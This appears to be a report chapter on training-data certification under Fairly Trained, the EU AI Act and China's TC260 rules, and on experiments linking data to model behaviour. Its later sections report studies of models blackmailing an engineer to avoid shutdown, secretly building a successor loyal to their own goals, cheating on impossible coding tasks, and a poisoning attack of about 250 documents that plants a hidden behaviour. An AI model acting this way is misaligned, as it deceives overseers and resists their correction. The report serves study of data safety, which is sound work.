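A licence determines who may copy a text, not whether the text is true or what a model will learn from it. A household manual from 1890 that recommends opium syrup for a teething baby is free for anyone to use, while this year's guidance for paediatricians may be under copyright. Openly licensed forums contain some wrong answers. Kandpal and colleagues used classifiers to remove toxic text, and other software to remove email addresses and phone numbers, because their clearly licensed text still contained them.

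Fairly Trained's rule on sources would allow some harmful data and exclude some useful data. Suppose a company writes 5,000 conversations in which an assistant assures customers that a faulty heater is safe. The conversations meet the rule because the company owns them, but a chatbot fine-tuned on them would probably learn to mislead people. Now suppose a small developer makes its model safer by training it on 5,000 polite refusals of dangerous requests, all written by a leading chatbot. The developer would lose its certificate if that chatbot was trained on scraped text.

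Licensing changes the mix of texts a model is trained on, with more patents and court decisions and fewer personal blogs. That may make the model more careful in some ways and less considerate in others. A buyer can't tell from the certificate how the model will be affected, because two developers with equally good licences can choose entirely different texts.

### Official copyright certification

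A certificate of consent is easy to mistake for a legal ruling. Music Business Worldwide's *Non-profit Fairly Trained certifies an AI large language model* reported that KL3M had been certified as "free of copyright infringement", but Fairly Trained checks less than that. Matulionyte examines Han's proposal for a designated body to carry out confidential copyright checks. Those checks would come closer to showing that a model is free of infringement, because the body would see the files.

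Matulionyte's main objection is that there are too many items to check. One dataset behind the image generator Stable Diffusion contains 5.65 billion pairs of images and text. If checking each pair took one minute, the job would take about 47,000 people working full-time for a year. A minute would rarely be enough, because the checker would have to identify the author, find out whether and when the author died, and trace anyone to whom the author had transferred the rights. Libraries faced the same problem with "orphan works" when they began digitising their collections.

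#### Wrong licence labels

Software could read licence labels much faster, but the labels are often missing or wrong. Mahari, Chen and colleagues worked with legal experts to trace the licences of 1,858 fine-tuning datasets for *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023). More than 70 per cent of the licences on the popular hosting sites GitHub and Hugging Face were unspecified. Of the Hugging Face licences they analysed, 66 per cent belonged in a different category of permitted use from the one shown, and the label was often more permissive than the dataset's author had intended. A developer could have trained a commercial product in good faith on data released only for research.

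Mahari and colleagues reduced the share of unspecified licences from 72 per cent to 30 per cent by checking the original papers and repositories. Much of the missing information therefore exists, but someone has to look for it. But they recorded the licence each dataset's author had chosen, and that author may not have owned the underlying text. Kandpal and colleagues describe a related problem, licence laundering, in which someone reposts a protected work under an open licence they had no right to grant. They add that an open licence on a large web collection may cover only the collection, leaving the rights in each document with its author.

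Because of these errors, an honest applicant to Fairly Trained that relied on the labels could submit an accurate list of its datasets and still have trained on work whose owners never agreed to its use.

#### Different laws and higher costs

Even perfect records would not settle every case, because copyright rules differ between countries. Matulionyte explains that EU law allows commercial developers to mine protected works unless the owner has opted out, while the British exception covers only non-commercial use. American courts decide fair use case by case. The EU's AI Act also suggests that a model offered in the EU should comply with EU copyright law even if the developer trained it elsewhere. A certifier would have to choose which laws to apply, and a court could later disagree with its interpretation.

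Fairly Trained avoids most of these questions by requiring permission, which a developer can rely on whether or not a country's exceptions would have covered the use. But its requirement that public-domain works be free to use everywhere is hard to meet. A book published in 1925 by an author who died in 1960 is free to use in the United States but under copyright in the EU until the end of 2030. The Common Pile uses the American rule to decide which old books to include, so a model trained on it might not qualify for certification.

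Developers would have to pay for an official certificate on top of the licences, and Matulionyte expects them to pass the cost on to users. Authors might also remain dissatisfied, because some countries give them a right to be named when others use their work, and a confidential certificate would not show which models were trained on it.

#### Datasets that can be certified

These objections are weaker for the small or simple datasets that Matulionyte considers certifiable, such as a set of medical images that copyright doesn't protect, or a collection whose owners have each signed a contract with the developer. Most of Fairly Trained's music companies probably have datasets like these, since one contract with a label can cover thousands of songs.

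The Common Pile suggests that the method can work for some much larger datasets if the developer checks sources instead of single items. Kandpal and colleagues selected about 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and took 1.1 million openly licensed videos from them, roughly 550 per channel. They also reviewed the 1,000 largest websites in their web collection and left out whole sources whose licence information they didn't trust. They warn that some mislabelled text probably remains, so a certifier would need to state what error rate it tolerates.

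Certification works only if the developer considers rights when choosing its data sources. A developer that has already trained on a general web crawl can't qualify by improving its records, and would have to train a new model on different data.

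## Data rules in the European Union and China: describing data and sampling it

Fairly Trained relies on what developers tell it, and a developer that dislikes its terms can choose not to apply. The European Union and China have gone further by including rules about training data in their regulation of AI. EU law mostly requires developers to describe their data and justify how they prepared it. China also expects developers to draw a random sample of the training text and count the items that fail.

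### Public summaries of training content

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has separate data rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for systems with high-risk uses, such as recruitment. Under Article 53(1)(d), the developer of a general-purpose model must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty on 2 August 2026.

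Developers summarise their training data in a six-page template from the AI Office. They list their sources under headings such as public datasets, scraped web pages, user data and synthetic data, and explain how they respected owners' objections to text mining and removed illegal content. The summary's stated aim is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, so it can't fairly be expected to predict a model's behaviour, and only the question about illegal content has much to do with behaviour.

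In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for published summaries of training content (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI, but found four from smaller projects and companies and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They scored all five against up to 242 criteria, giving more weight to the important questions. A transparency score covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness score covers whether readers can find and understand it.

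| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The four official summaries were mostly good, but their developers were probably among those with the least to hide. Bria, for example, trains only on licensed data, which the template lets a developer describe briefly. In its document, Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained on public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Blankvoort and colleagues weren't sure that Microsoft meant the document as its official summary.

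These scores rate only the summaries. The assessors couldn't compare each summary with everything its developer had trained on, so a developer that left out a dataset could still get an A. Even an honest summary can leave out most of a model's training. For example, SpeakLeash made Bielik by fine-tuning a Mistral model, and the researchers found no published summary from Mistral.

Blankvoort and colleagues asked the four developers with official summaries to discuss the results, but only the Apertus team had replied when the paper was written. It confirmed the problems and said it would take them into account in its next summary. Outside review may therefore improve that team's documentation, but it gives the team no reason to change its data.

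### What a list of sources leaves out

California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, and the summary must cover twelve categories. xAI argued that the law would expose its trade secrets and force it to speak. A federal court ruled against the company in March, and xAI is appealing.

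Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, calls early compliance with both laws vague. For example, OpenAI's California disclosure mentions public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, human-labelled data, and user data, a list that almost any large developer could write.

Orr's main objection would apply even to much more detailed lists. They show what went into a dataset but not why, and the reasons determine whose writing the developer includes. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run web crawlers, programs that collect pages automatically, but outsiders don't know how the crawlers choose which pages to visit. Research on other crawlers suggests that these choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Orr adds that developers improvise when they build datasets, then document them as if they had followed a plan.

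Suppose two developers report training on "public web pages, filtered for quality". One removes pages with spelling mistakes, which discards many posts by people writing in a second language. The other removes pages with sexual words, which discards much of the web's advice on contraception. Their models could differ noticeably in both areas, although their summaries are identical.

Publishing a developer's reasons for a filter would help an outsider decide what to test. The outsider would still need to run the test, because a developer can have a sensible reason for a filter and be wrong about its effect.

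### Quality rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act places more requirements on developers whose systems have high-risk uses. These include recruitment, credit scoring, face recognition and safety components in products such as medical devices. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, covers how developers handle data and what the data are like.

Developers must have suitable practices for collecting, labelling and cleaning data. They must look for biases that could endanger people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps against them. The data must be relevant to the system's purpose, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The Commission's summary of the article says without that qualification that the data must be free of errors, but the summary has no legal force.

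Whether training data are representative is much more likely to affect what a system does than whether they are licensed. A recruitment tool trained on very few successful applicants over fifty may well underrate older applicants. But the law doesn't say how many would be enough. If 8 per cent of the applicants in the training data are over fifty, in a country where 30 per cent of job-seekers are, the developer has to decide for itself whether the data are "sufficiently representative".

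Under Article 10, whether data is good enough also depends on the system's intended purpose. Ten years of applications to French hospitals might be good data for recruiting nurses in Lyon but poor data for recruiting welders in Gdańsk. A company that sells the dataset can't promise that it satisfies Article 10, because that depends on what the customer builds.

Developers have also had trouble checking for bias. To tell whether a tool rejects more people from one ethnic group, they need to know applicants' ethnicity, and data-protection law restricts their use of that information. The AI Act already made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends that exception to other AI systems and models where using such data is strictly necessary, but it doesn't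 require their developers to check for bias.

#### Who checks, and from when

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | An outside body, or the developer if it has fully applied harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 |
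| Other listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market when the rules begin doesn't have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. A company could launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and sell copies of it for years without complying with Article 10.

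The European Commission's *Article 43* page shows that developers assess themselves for most of the listed uses, without an outside body. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to these uses.

A developer that needs an outside assessor normally chooses one from the approved bodies, as PIP chose TÜV Rheinland. The assessor has better access than Fairly Trained does. According to the European Commission's *Annex 7* page, it must get full access to the training, validation and testing datasets where this is relevant and necessary for its work. But this right of access doesn't oblige the assessor to check a set number of records, and an assessor that wants to keep its client can decide that the documentation is enough.

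Henry, who founded Veraxis, argues in *The Article 10 verification gap* that regulators have no technical means of verifying a developer's dataset documents. This goes too far, since the AI Act lets regulators examine the datasets of high-risk systems as well as the documents. But examining a dataset doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on it. Henry has proposed cryptographic fingerprints to the Commission as a solution. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the whole dataset, and it changes if anyone alters a single record. It would expose later additions to the dataset, but a developer could still fingerprint one dataset and train on another.

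### The missing standard for datasets

The AI Act leaves details such as how to measure representativeness to harmonised standards, which are European technical standards listed in the EU's Official Journal. A developer that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026 only one harmonised standard was available, EN 18286, which covers the developer's quality-management system. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced its listing on 19 October. The first official route to compliance is therefore a standard related to ISO 9001, which changed how some firms worked, though there is little evidence that it improved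 their products.

The standard that would matter most here is prEN 18284, *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) still listed it as under development in July, along with a standard on bias, and the October update reported no further publications. According to *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, the project notice from the German standards body DIN, the standard will define metrics for whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. An assessor could then test a dataset instead of only reading a description of it.

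Agreeing on those metrics has been slow. In June 2025 slides titled *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport, who convenes the responsible working group, asked for more input on dataset governance and help with measures of bias. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how the standards bodies do this work in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*.

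Data quality can be measured directly, though. ETSI, another European standards body, has published 18 metrics for the quality of AI data. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) reports that trials on real datasets found privacy risks and gender bias. A regulator would still have to decide how much bias to allow.

Outside checking of biometric systems may decrease when the missing standards arrive. The developer of a face-recognition system has to use an outside assessor until harmonised standards cover the requirements, but can then assess itself if it applies those standards in full.

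### The certificates data suppliers already use

Companies that sell training data already advertise certificates based on international standards. Defined.ai, which supplies recordings, text and images, holds one for ISO/IEC 42001. Its *AI Governance* (2026) says the certificate "directly addresses" the EU's data requirements for high-risk systems and gives customers "independently audited evidence of compliance".

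ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. As with ISO 9001, certification covers procedures. An auditor checks that the company has policies for AI, assigns responsibility for them, assesses risks and reviews its own performance. The auditor may look at some datasets, but the certificate doesn't cover any particular one. A customer that buys 10,000 hours of recorded speech from a certified company still has to find out whether the speakers have the same accents as its users.

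Defined.ai therefore claims too much for its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate is evidence that the supplier keeps records a customer will need, such as records of speakers' consent. But ISO/IEC 42001 isn't a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so certification creates no presumption of compliance, and the supplier's auditor can't know what the customer will use the recordings for.

ISO/IEC 5259 is a series of standards on data quality for machine learning. CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2* (2024) describes quality measures and how to report them, so an organisation can use it to test data. CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2024) covers a quality-management process but "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics". CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2024) sets out a common way of organising data-quality work, including how people label data.

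A supplier that claims to follow ISO/IEC 5259 may have measured the error rate in every dataset it sells, or may only have a procedure for improving quality. Buyers should ask which part of the standard it follows and what it measured. Even Part 2, which covers measurement, doesn't set an acceptable error rate, so buyers have to decide that themselves.

Chinese experts led the work on the fourth part. Yicai's *中国牵头制定！这一国际标准成30余个欧洲国家重要技术参考* (2026), based on information from China's National Data Administration, says that European bodies have adopted it as a reference for assessing AI compliance in more than 30 countries. The standard covers process, but domestically China asks developers to test the data itself.

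### How China samples training data

In China, a developer whose chatbot could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The assessment follows *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which the standards committee TC260 published as TC260-003 in February 2024. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and kept its approach to sampling. The national standard is formally a recommendation, but a developer that needs approval has good reason to follow it.

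Before collecting data, the developer must assess each source, such as a website, and avoid any in which more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy" under China's internet rules. It must check again after collecting the text, and it can't train on material from a source that exceeds the limit. It must also keep licences, contracts or collection records that show where the data came from.

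Next, the developer tests samples of the combined training data, then the finished model's answers.

| What the developer tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training items, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training items, scanned by software | 10% of all items | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about the listed risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
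| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

A training item fails if it contains any of 31 listed risks. Some are political, such as inciting the overthrow of the socialist system, while others, such as ethnic discrimination and invasion of privacy, would be on a similar list in most countries. A corpus can therefore pass because it has been censored effectively, so a European buyer who saw a 99 per cent pass rate would need to know which risks the reviewers checked for.

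The developer may do all this testing itself or hire an outside firm, and it writes its own bank of test questions. China's system is therefore no more independent than self-assessment in the EU, although the regulator reviews the results and can test the chatbot. Its advantage is that someone else could repeat the sampling. If a developer reports 1 per cent unacceptable items and a second team draws a new sample from the same data and finds 6 per cent, the developer would need to explain the difference. The EU's requirement that a dataset be "sufficiently representative" is harder to check, because two experts could disagree indefinitely about whether a dataset meets it.

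### What a sample of 4,000 can detect

A random sample of 4,000 items is large enough for the check that China's rule requires. The sample passes if no more than 160 items, or 4 per cent, are unacceptable. A developer that finds exactly 160 can be 95 per cent confident that the true share in the whole dataset is between about 3.4 and 4.6 per cent. This margin is the same whether the dataset has a million items or a billion.

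But 4 per cent of a billion documents is 40 million. The rule limits the overall proportion of unacceptable text and was not designed to keep out every dangerous document.

A stricter pass mark wouldn't solve this. Suppose the readers find nothing wrong with any of the 4,000 items. If 0.075 per cent of the corpus were bad, the chance of drawing 4,000 good items in a row would be 0.99925 to the power of 4,000, or about 5 per cent. A perfect sample therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that less than about 0.075 per cent of the corpus is bad. A corpus of a billion documents could still contain up to about 750,000 bad ones.

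In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a language model. If a billion documents include 250 of these, a random sample of 4,000 has about a 0.1 per cent chance of containing even one. For a 95 per cent chance, the developer would have to sample about 12 million. Checking those at one minute each would take 100 people a year of full-time work, and they would have to recognise a malicious document when they saw it.

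China's software check covers far more text. A tenth of a billion-document corpus is 100 million documents, which would include 25 of the 250 on average. But the software screens for listed keywords and familiar kinds of bad content, so it may miss a document written to look harmless. Even if it flagged all 25, the corpus would pass, because the 98 per cent pass mark allows two million failures in a sample of that size. The check would help only if the developer investigated unusual failures instead of just counting them.

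Sampling works much better for fine-tuning data. In the earlier example of 200 harmful conversations among 200,000, reading 4,000 conversations instead of 1,000 would cut the chance of finding none of the harmful ones from 37 per cent to about 2 per cent.

### Whether the rules changed any models

China's rules seem to have changed how chatbots behave, though the evidence suggests this is mainly because officials test the chatbots' answers. The Financial Times article *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) describes officials putting questions to companies' models. An employee of one company said its model failed this test the first time for unclear reasons and passed months later, after some guesswork and adjustment. According to the same article, developers also remove problematic material from their training data, so the data rules may have contributed.

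A developer can pass the answer tests without changing its pretraining data, by fine-tuning the model to refuse certain questions or by adding a separate filter that blocks unacceptable answers. Wired's *Here's How DeepSeek Censorship Actually Works* (2025) compared the Chinese company DeepSeek's own app with copies of the same model running elsewhere. The app sometimes began an answer on a sensitive subject and then replaced it with a refusal. The other copies lacked that filter and answered more questions, but some of their answers still followed the Chinese government's line. The filter therefore explains part of the behaviour and training the rest, but the comparison can't show whether pretraining or fine-tuning was responsible.

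TC260-003 introduced data sampling and answer tests together and for the same companies, so comparing chatbots from before and after 2024 can't separate the effects of the two. The Gujarat audit reform had the same limitation, but the researchers who studied it had a control group. Comparing pretrained models before any fine-tuning would be more informative, because neither refusal training nor an output filter would have affected them. To isolate the effect of the data, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models on text with and without the material the rules exclude.

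## Experiments in which changing the training data changed the model

Several research teams have trained otherwise identical models on different versions of the same text, a comparison missing from the Chinese evidence. Some removed a dangerous subject from the pretraining data, and others added documents about how AI systems behave. Few could afford to train each version more than once, so chance may explain small differences between models, but some differences are large.

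### Removing hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether removing text about a subject from the training data keeps a model from learning it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One model trained on the unfiltered data. For another, they used software to search every document for terms linked to biological threats, and dropped any that contained at least two of those terms. This removed about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9 per cent of the documents in a shorter second stage. They used some of the remaining text twice so that both models trained on the same amount.

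The team then asked the models published questions about virology, the genetic engineering of viruses and similar topics. These questions are harmless, but they are a proxy for knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. The unfiltered model answered about half of the standard multiple-choice questions correctly, where guessing would give a quarter. In a harder version, which made the models judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered model did no better than guessing. It showed no measurable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. A version of the filter with a second stage of checking used less than 1 per cent of the computing power that training required.

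Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a small language model to score every pretraining document for dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed the documents with high scores, and trained a new model, whose size they describe only as "medium", on the rest. Its accuracy on hazardous questions was 30.8 per cent, compared with 33.7 per cent without filtering. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, but only 29 correct answers per 1,000 questions. The model showed no significant loss in general knowledge, science, mathematics, prose or code.

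The two teams set their filters differently, which may explain part of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much text so that little hazardous material would get through, while Chen and colleagues chose a setting that left the model's other abilities intact. A certificate could truthfully state that either team had filtered its data for weapons information, even though one model ended up with far less knowledge of weapons than the other.

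#### Larger models

The effect of filtering seems to grow with the size of the model, at least up to a few billion parameters. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed whole medical documents from the training data, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the computing power. When they removed single tokens instead, the fraction was less than one seven-thousandth. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and kept their knowledge of unrelated subjects, though token filtering slightly weakened their knowledge of biology.

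Token filtering would complicate an audit. In one version, the medical words stay in the dataset, but the training software ignores them when it adjusts the model's parameters. An auditor who read the files would find all the medical text and might fail the dataset, even though the model had learned almost no medicine from it.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 5 billion parameters. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models again widened with size on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others. Even the largest of these models was slightly smaller than the *Deep Ignorance* models and far smaller than leading commercial ones.

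### Putting the knowledge back

A developer may keep training a model after an audit, and anyone can retrain a model whose parameters are public. O'Brien and colleagues tested both situations. When they fine-tuned models pretrained on filtered data on ordinary Wikipedia text, the models' scores on hazardous biology did not rise. The same fine-tuning quickly undid another safeguard, which suppresses dangerous knowledge after pretraining. Routine updates on unrelated text therefore need not undo the benefit of filtering pretraining data well.

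Filtering protects less well against deliberate retraining. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining could resist. But 300 million tokens is less than 0.06 per cent of their original training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone with suitable data could undo the effect of the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100 of computing time.

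They reached a similar figure in their own experiments on models that predict protein properties. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, noticeably worse at predicting how mutations affect viruses, but left its performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored this ability. Restoring the ability to predict hidden parts of viral protein sequences cost the most, about $80 of computing time.

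For hazardous text, the data may cost much more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that specialists spent more than $200,000 building the biology questions and matching documents used in their study, along with similar sets for other subjects. Protein sequences are easier to obtain because public databases contain them.

A filtered model can use the missing information without being retrained if the prompt contains it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given each abstract with its question. A chatbot with a web-search tool could find such a passage itself, so a certificate for its pretraining data would predict only what it can answer without the tool. Combining the filter with the rival safeguard made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination withstood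 both retraining and a helpful passage in the prompt.

### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Besides keeping models ignorant of subjects such as virology, supporters of data certificates hope to improve models' conduct, for example their honesty with users. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave like the AI systems described in their training data. The web contains many stories and articles in which AI systems deceive people or seize power, and a model acting as an AI assistant might imitate them. Researchers call such behaviour misaligned when it goes against what the system's developers intend.

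The team trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and gave each one 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the designing AI's own goals. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

| What the model read | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Scenarios not covered |
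|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1 per cent of the training text. Other language models wrote roughly 2,800 of them for each scenario in the middle column, which is close to teaching to the test. The last column is better evidence because the team had no documents written for those scenarios, and the improvement there was just as striking.

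All four versions then went through the same fine-tuning, which included examples of safe behaviour. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version whose training data included documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the version trained on ordinary web text. It also lost some ability, averaging 45 per cent instead of 49 on seven standard tests and scoring 74 per cent instead of 85 on easy science questions. When the team added the documents only in the last 1 per cent of training before fine-tuning, most of the benefit remained and the average test score fell by about two points.

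Removing discussion of AI helped much less than adding good examples. This matters because certifiers usually vouch that something is absent from the data. Judging data by its subject can also mislead. After fine-tuning, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary web text, so a certifier that rejected those documents as harmful would have favoured the worse model.

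#### Why knowledge and conduct differ

O'Brien and colleagues discuss other teams' attempts to make models safer by removing toxic text from the training data. After safety fine-tuning, some of those models were easier to trick into giving harmful answers than models trained on the toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. A model trained without instructions for growing a particular virus will probably get the method wrong. But a model trained without toxic text can still insult someone using words that appear in almost every novel, and it may need examples of insults in its training data to recognise one.

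The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which filtering appears to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering can affect later safety training. They tried to teach their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model trained without medical documents learned this badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with medical tokens replaced by a blank marker learned it better than the unfiltered model did. Two developers using different methods could therefore exclude the same subject equally thoroughly and get chatbots that respond differently to questions about it.

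### Whether better behaviour lasts

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested Tice and colleagues' documents in a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's commercial reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, a second on the same amount of text about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning.

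On Tice and colleagues' own scenarios, the copies ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together than in the original study. On most tests of ordinary conversation, including one for deception in situations drawn from real ChatGPT use, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad examples scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third copy. In tests that let the model act on its own, such as impossible programming tasks that test whether it cheats, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

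Both studies found that the documents affect answers to questions that closely resemble them, and that training on text about misbehaving AI doesn't necessarily make the finished model worse. They differ on how far the benefit of good examples extends. The amount of added text probably isn't the reason, because Tice and colleagues also got good results from about 500 million tokens added late in training. But they included safety examples in their fine-tuning and measured the result with two-option questions, whereas OpenAI left safety examples out. OpenAI's tests were also much closer to what a chatbot does for its users, so they are more relevant to a hospital choosing one.

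Anthropic had more success with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Claude on text about the company's constitution, a statement of the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AI characters who act on such principles. In one test, a fictional dilemma in which the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The gains from this kind of training lasted through reinforcement learning in their experiments. The result conflicts less with OpenAI's than it seems to, since a blackmail scenario was the one conversational test on which OpenAI's copy with good examples clearly beat the copy with bad ones.

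Kutasov and colleagues also showed that checking the content of training data may predict little about how a model will behave. Fine-tuning Claude on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passes up a chance to misbehave reduced its average rate of misconduct on three tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then generated new transcripts in which the assistant was more likely to explain the values behind its choice, and training on these reduced the rate to about 3 per cent. An auditor looking for bad behaviour would have found none in either set.

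#### A small amount of conflicting data

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used models of up to 110 billion parameters, far larger than those in the filtering experiments. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, and trained the largest model on 190 million tokens describing a charter for sharing the work fairly. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. In later cases where the fair choice was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

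The team changed 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, to favour the cheapest crew over the fair one, and repeated the fine-tuning. The model then followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. But in conversation it still described the charter accurately and endorsed it about as often as before, so a certifier that only interviewed the model would have missed the change.

The task was simple and fictional, and the team trained most versions only once. But the experiment shows how quickly a certificate for earlier training data could go out of date. In the opening example, the developer added 5,000 customer conversations to 200,000 audited ones, a slightly larger share than 2 per cent. If those conversations rewarded the chatbot for pleasing customers at the expense of accuracy, they might outweigh much of the certified text.

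Certifying only the fine-tuning data can miss the effects of earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different sets of principles, then fine-tuned them all on the same data. The models could end up with different values, even though a certificate for the fine-tuning data would have been the same for all of them.

### Why the filter's error rate matters

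The successful experiments share several features that most certificates lack. The researchers chose a narrow property that software could recognise, such as whether a document contains two terms from a list. They screened the whole dataset for it instead of checking a sample, and trained the model on exactly that dataset. Then they tested the finished model for the behaviour they had meant to change. They could therefore guarantee one of the four conditions for a certificate to matter, that the model trained on the treated data, and they measured another, whether the property affected behaviour. A certifier would have to establish both for a commercial model. None of these experiments tests whether developers would filter more carefully to earn a certificate.

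The remaining condition, that the data have the certified property, depends on how many mistakes the filter makes. Rathi and Radford measured the effect of these mistakes by deliberately mislabeling some tokens. Even a small increase in the error rate made a good filter much less effective, while further increases did less damage. Roland and colleagues compared filtering with their own method, which confines each subject to a separate part of the model. When they had labels for only part of the text on a dangerous subject, filtering was far less effective than their method at removing the model's ability in that subject.

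Suppose two developers each promise to remove instructions for making biological weapons, and each starts with 100 million documents, of which 20,000 contain such instructions. The first developer's filter misses 2 per cent of the 20,000 and leaves 400 in the data, while the second's misses 40 per cent and leaves 8,000. Both developers have a filtering policy, run the filter on every document and keep complete records, so both would pass an audit of their process.

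If the second developer's filter removes no harmless documents by mistake, it is wrong about only 8,000 documents in 100 million, so the developer could advertise it as more than 99.99 per cent accurate. A useful certificate would therefore have to state what share of the hazardous documents the filter missed. A random sample of 4,000 of the remaining documents, the minimum under China's rules, would probably contain none of the 8,000 it missed.

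A more aggressive filter misses less of the text it targets but removes more harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues' list of terms flagged 9.4 per cent of the documents in the second stage of training, and a trained classifier then cleared almost half of those. Rathi and Radford found that even an inaccurate filter can work if it removes enough text and the model is large enough, though models trained this way got somewhat worse at everything else. The certificate would also need to report wrongly removed text, because otherwise a developer could earn a perfect score by deleting most of its biology text.

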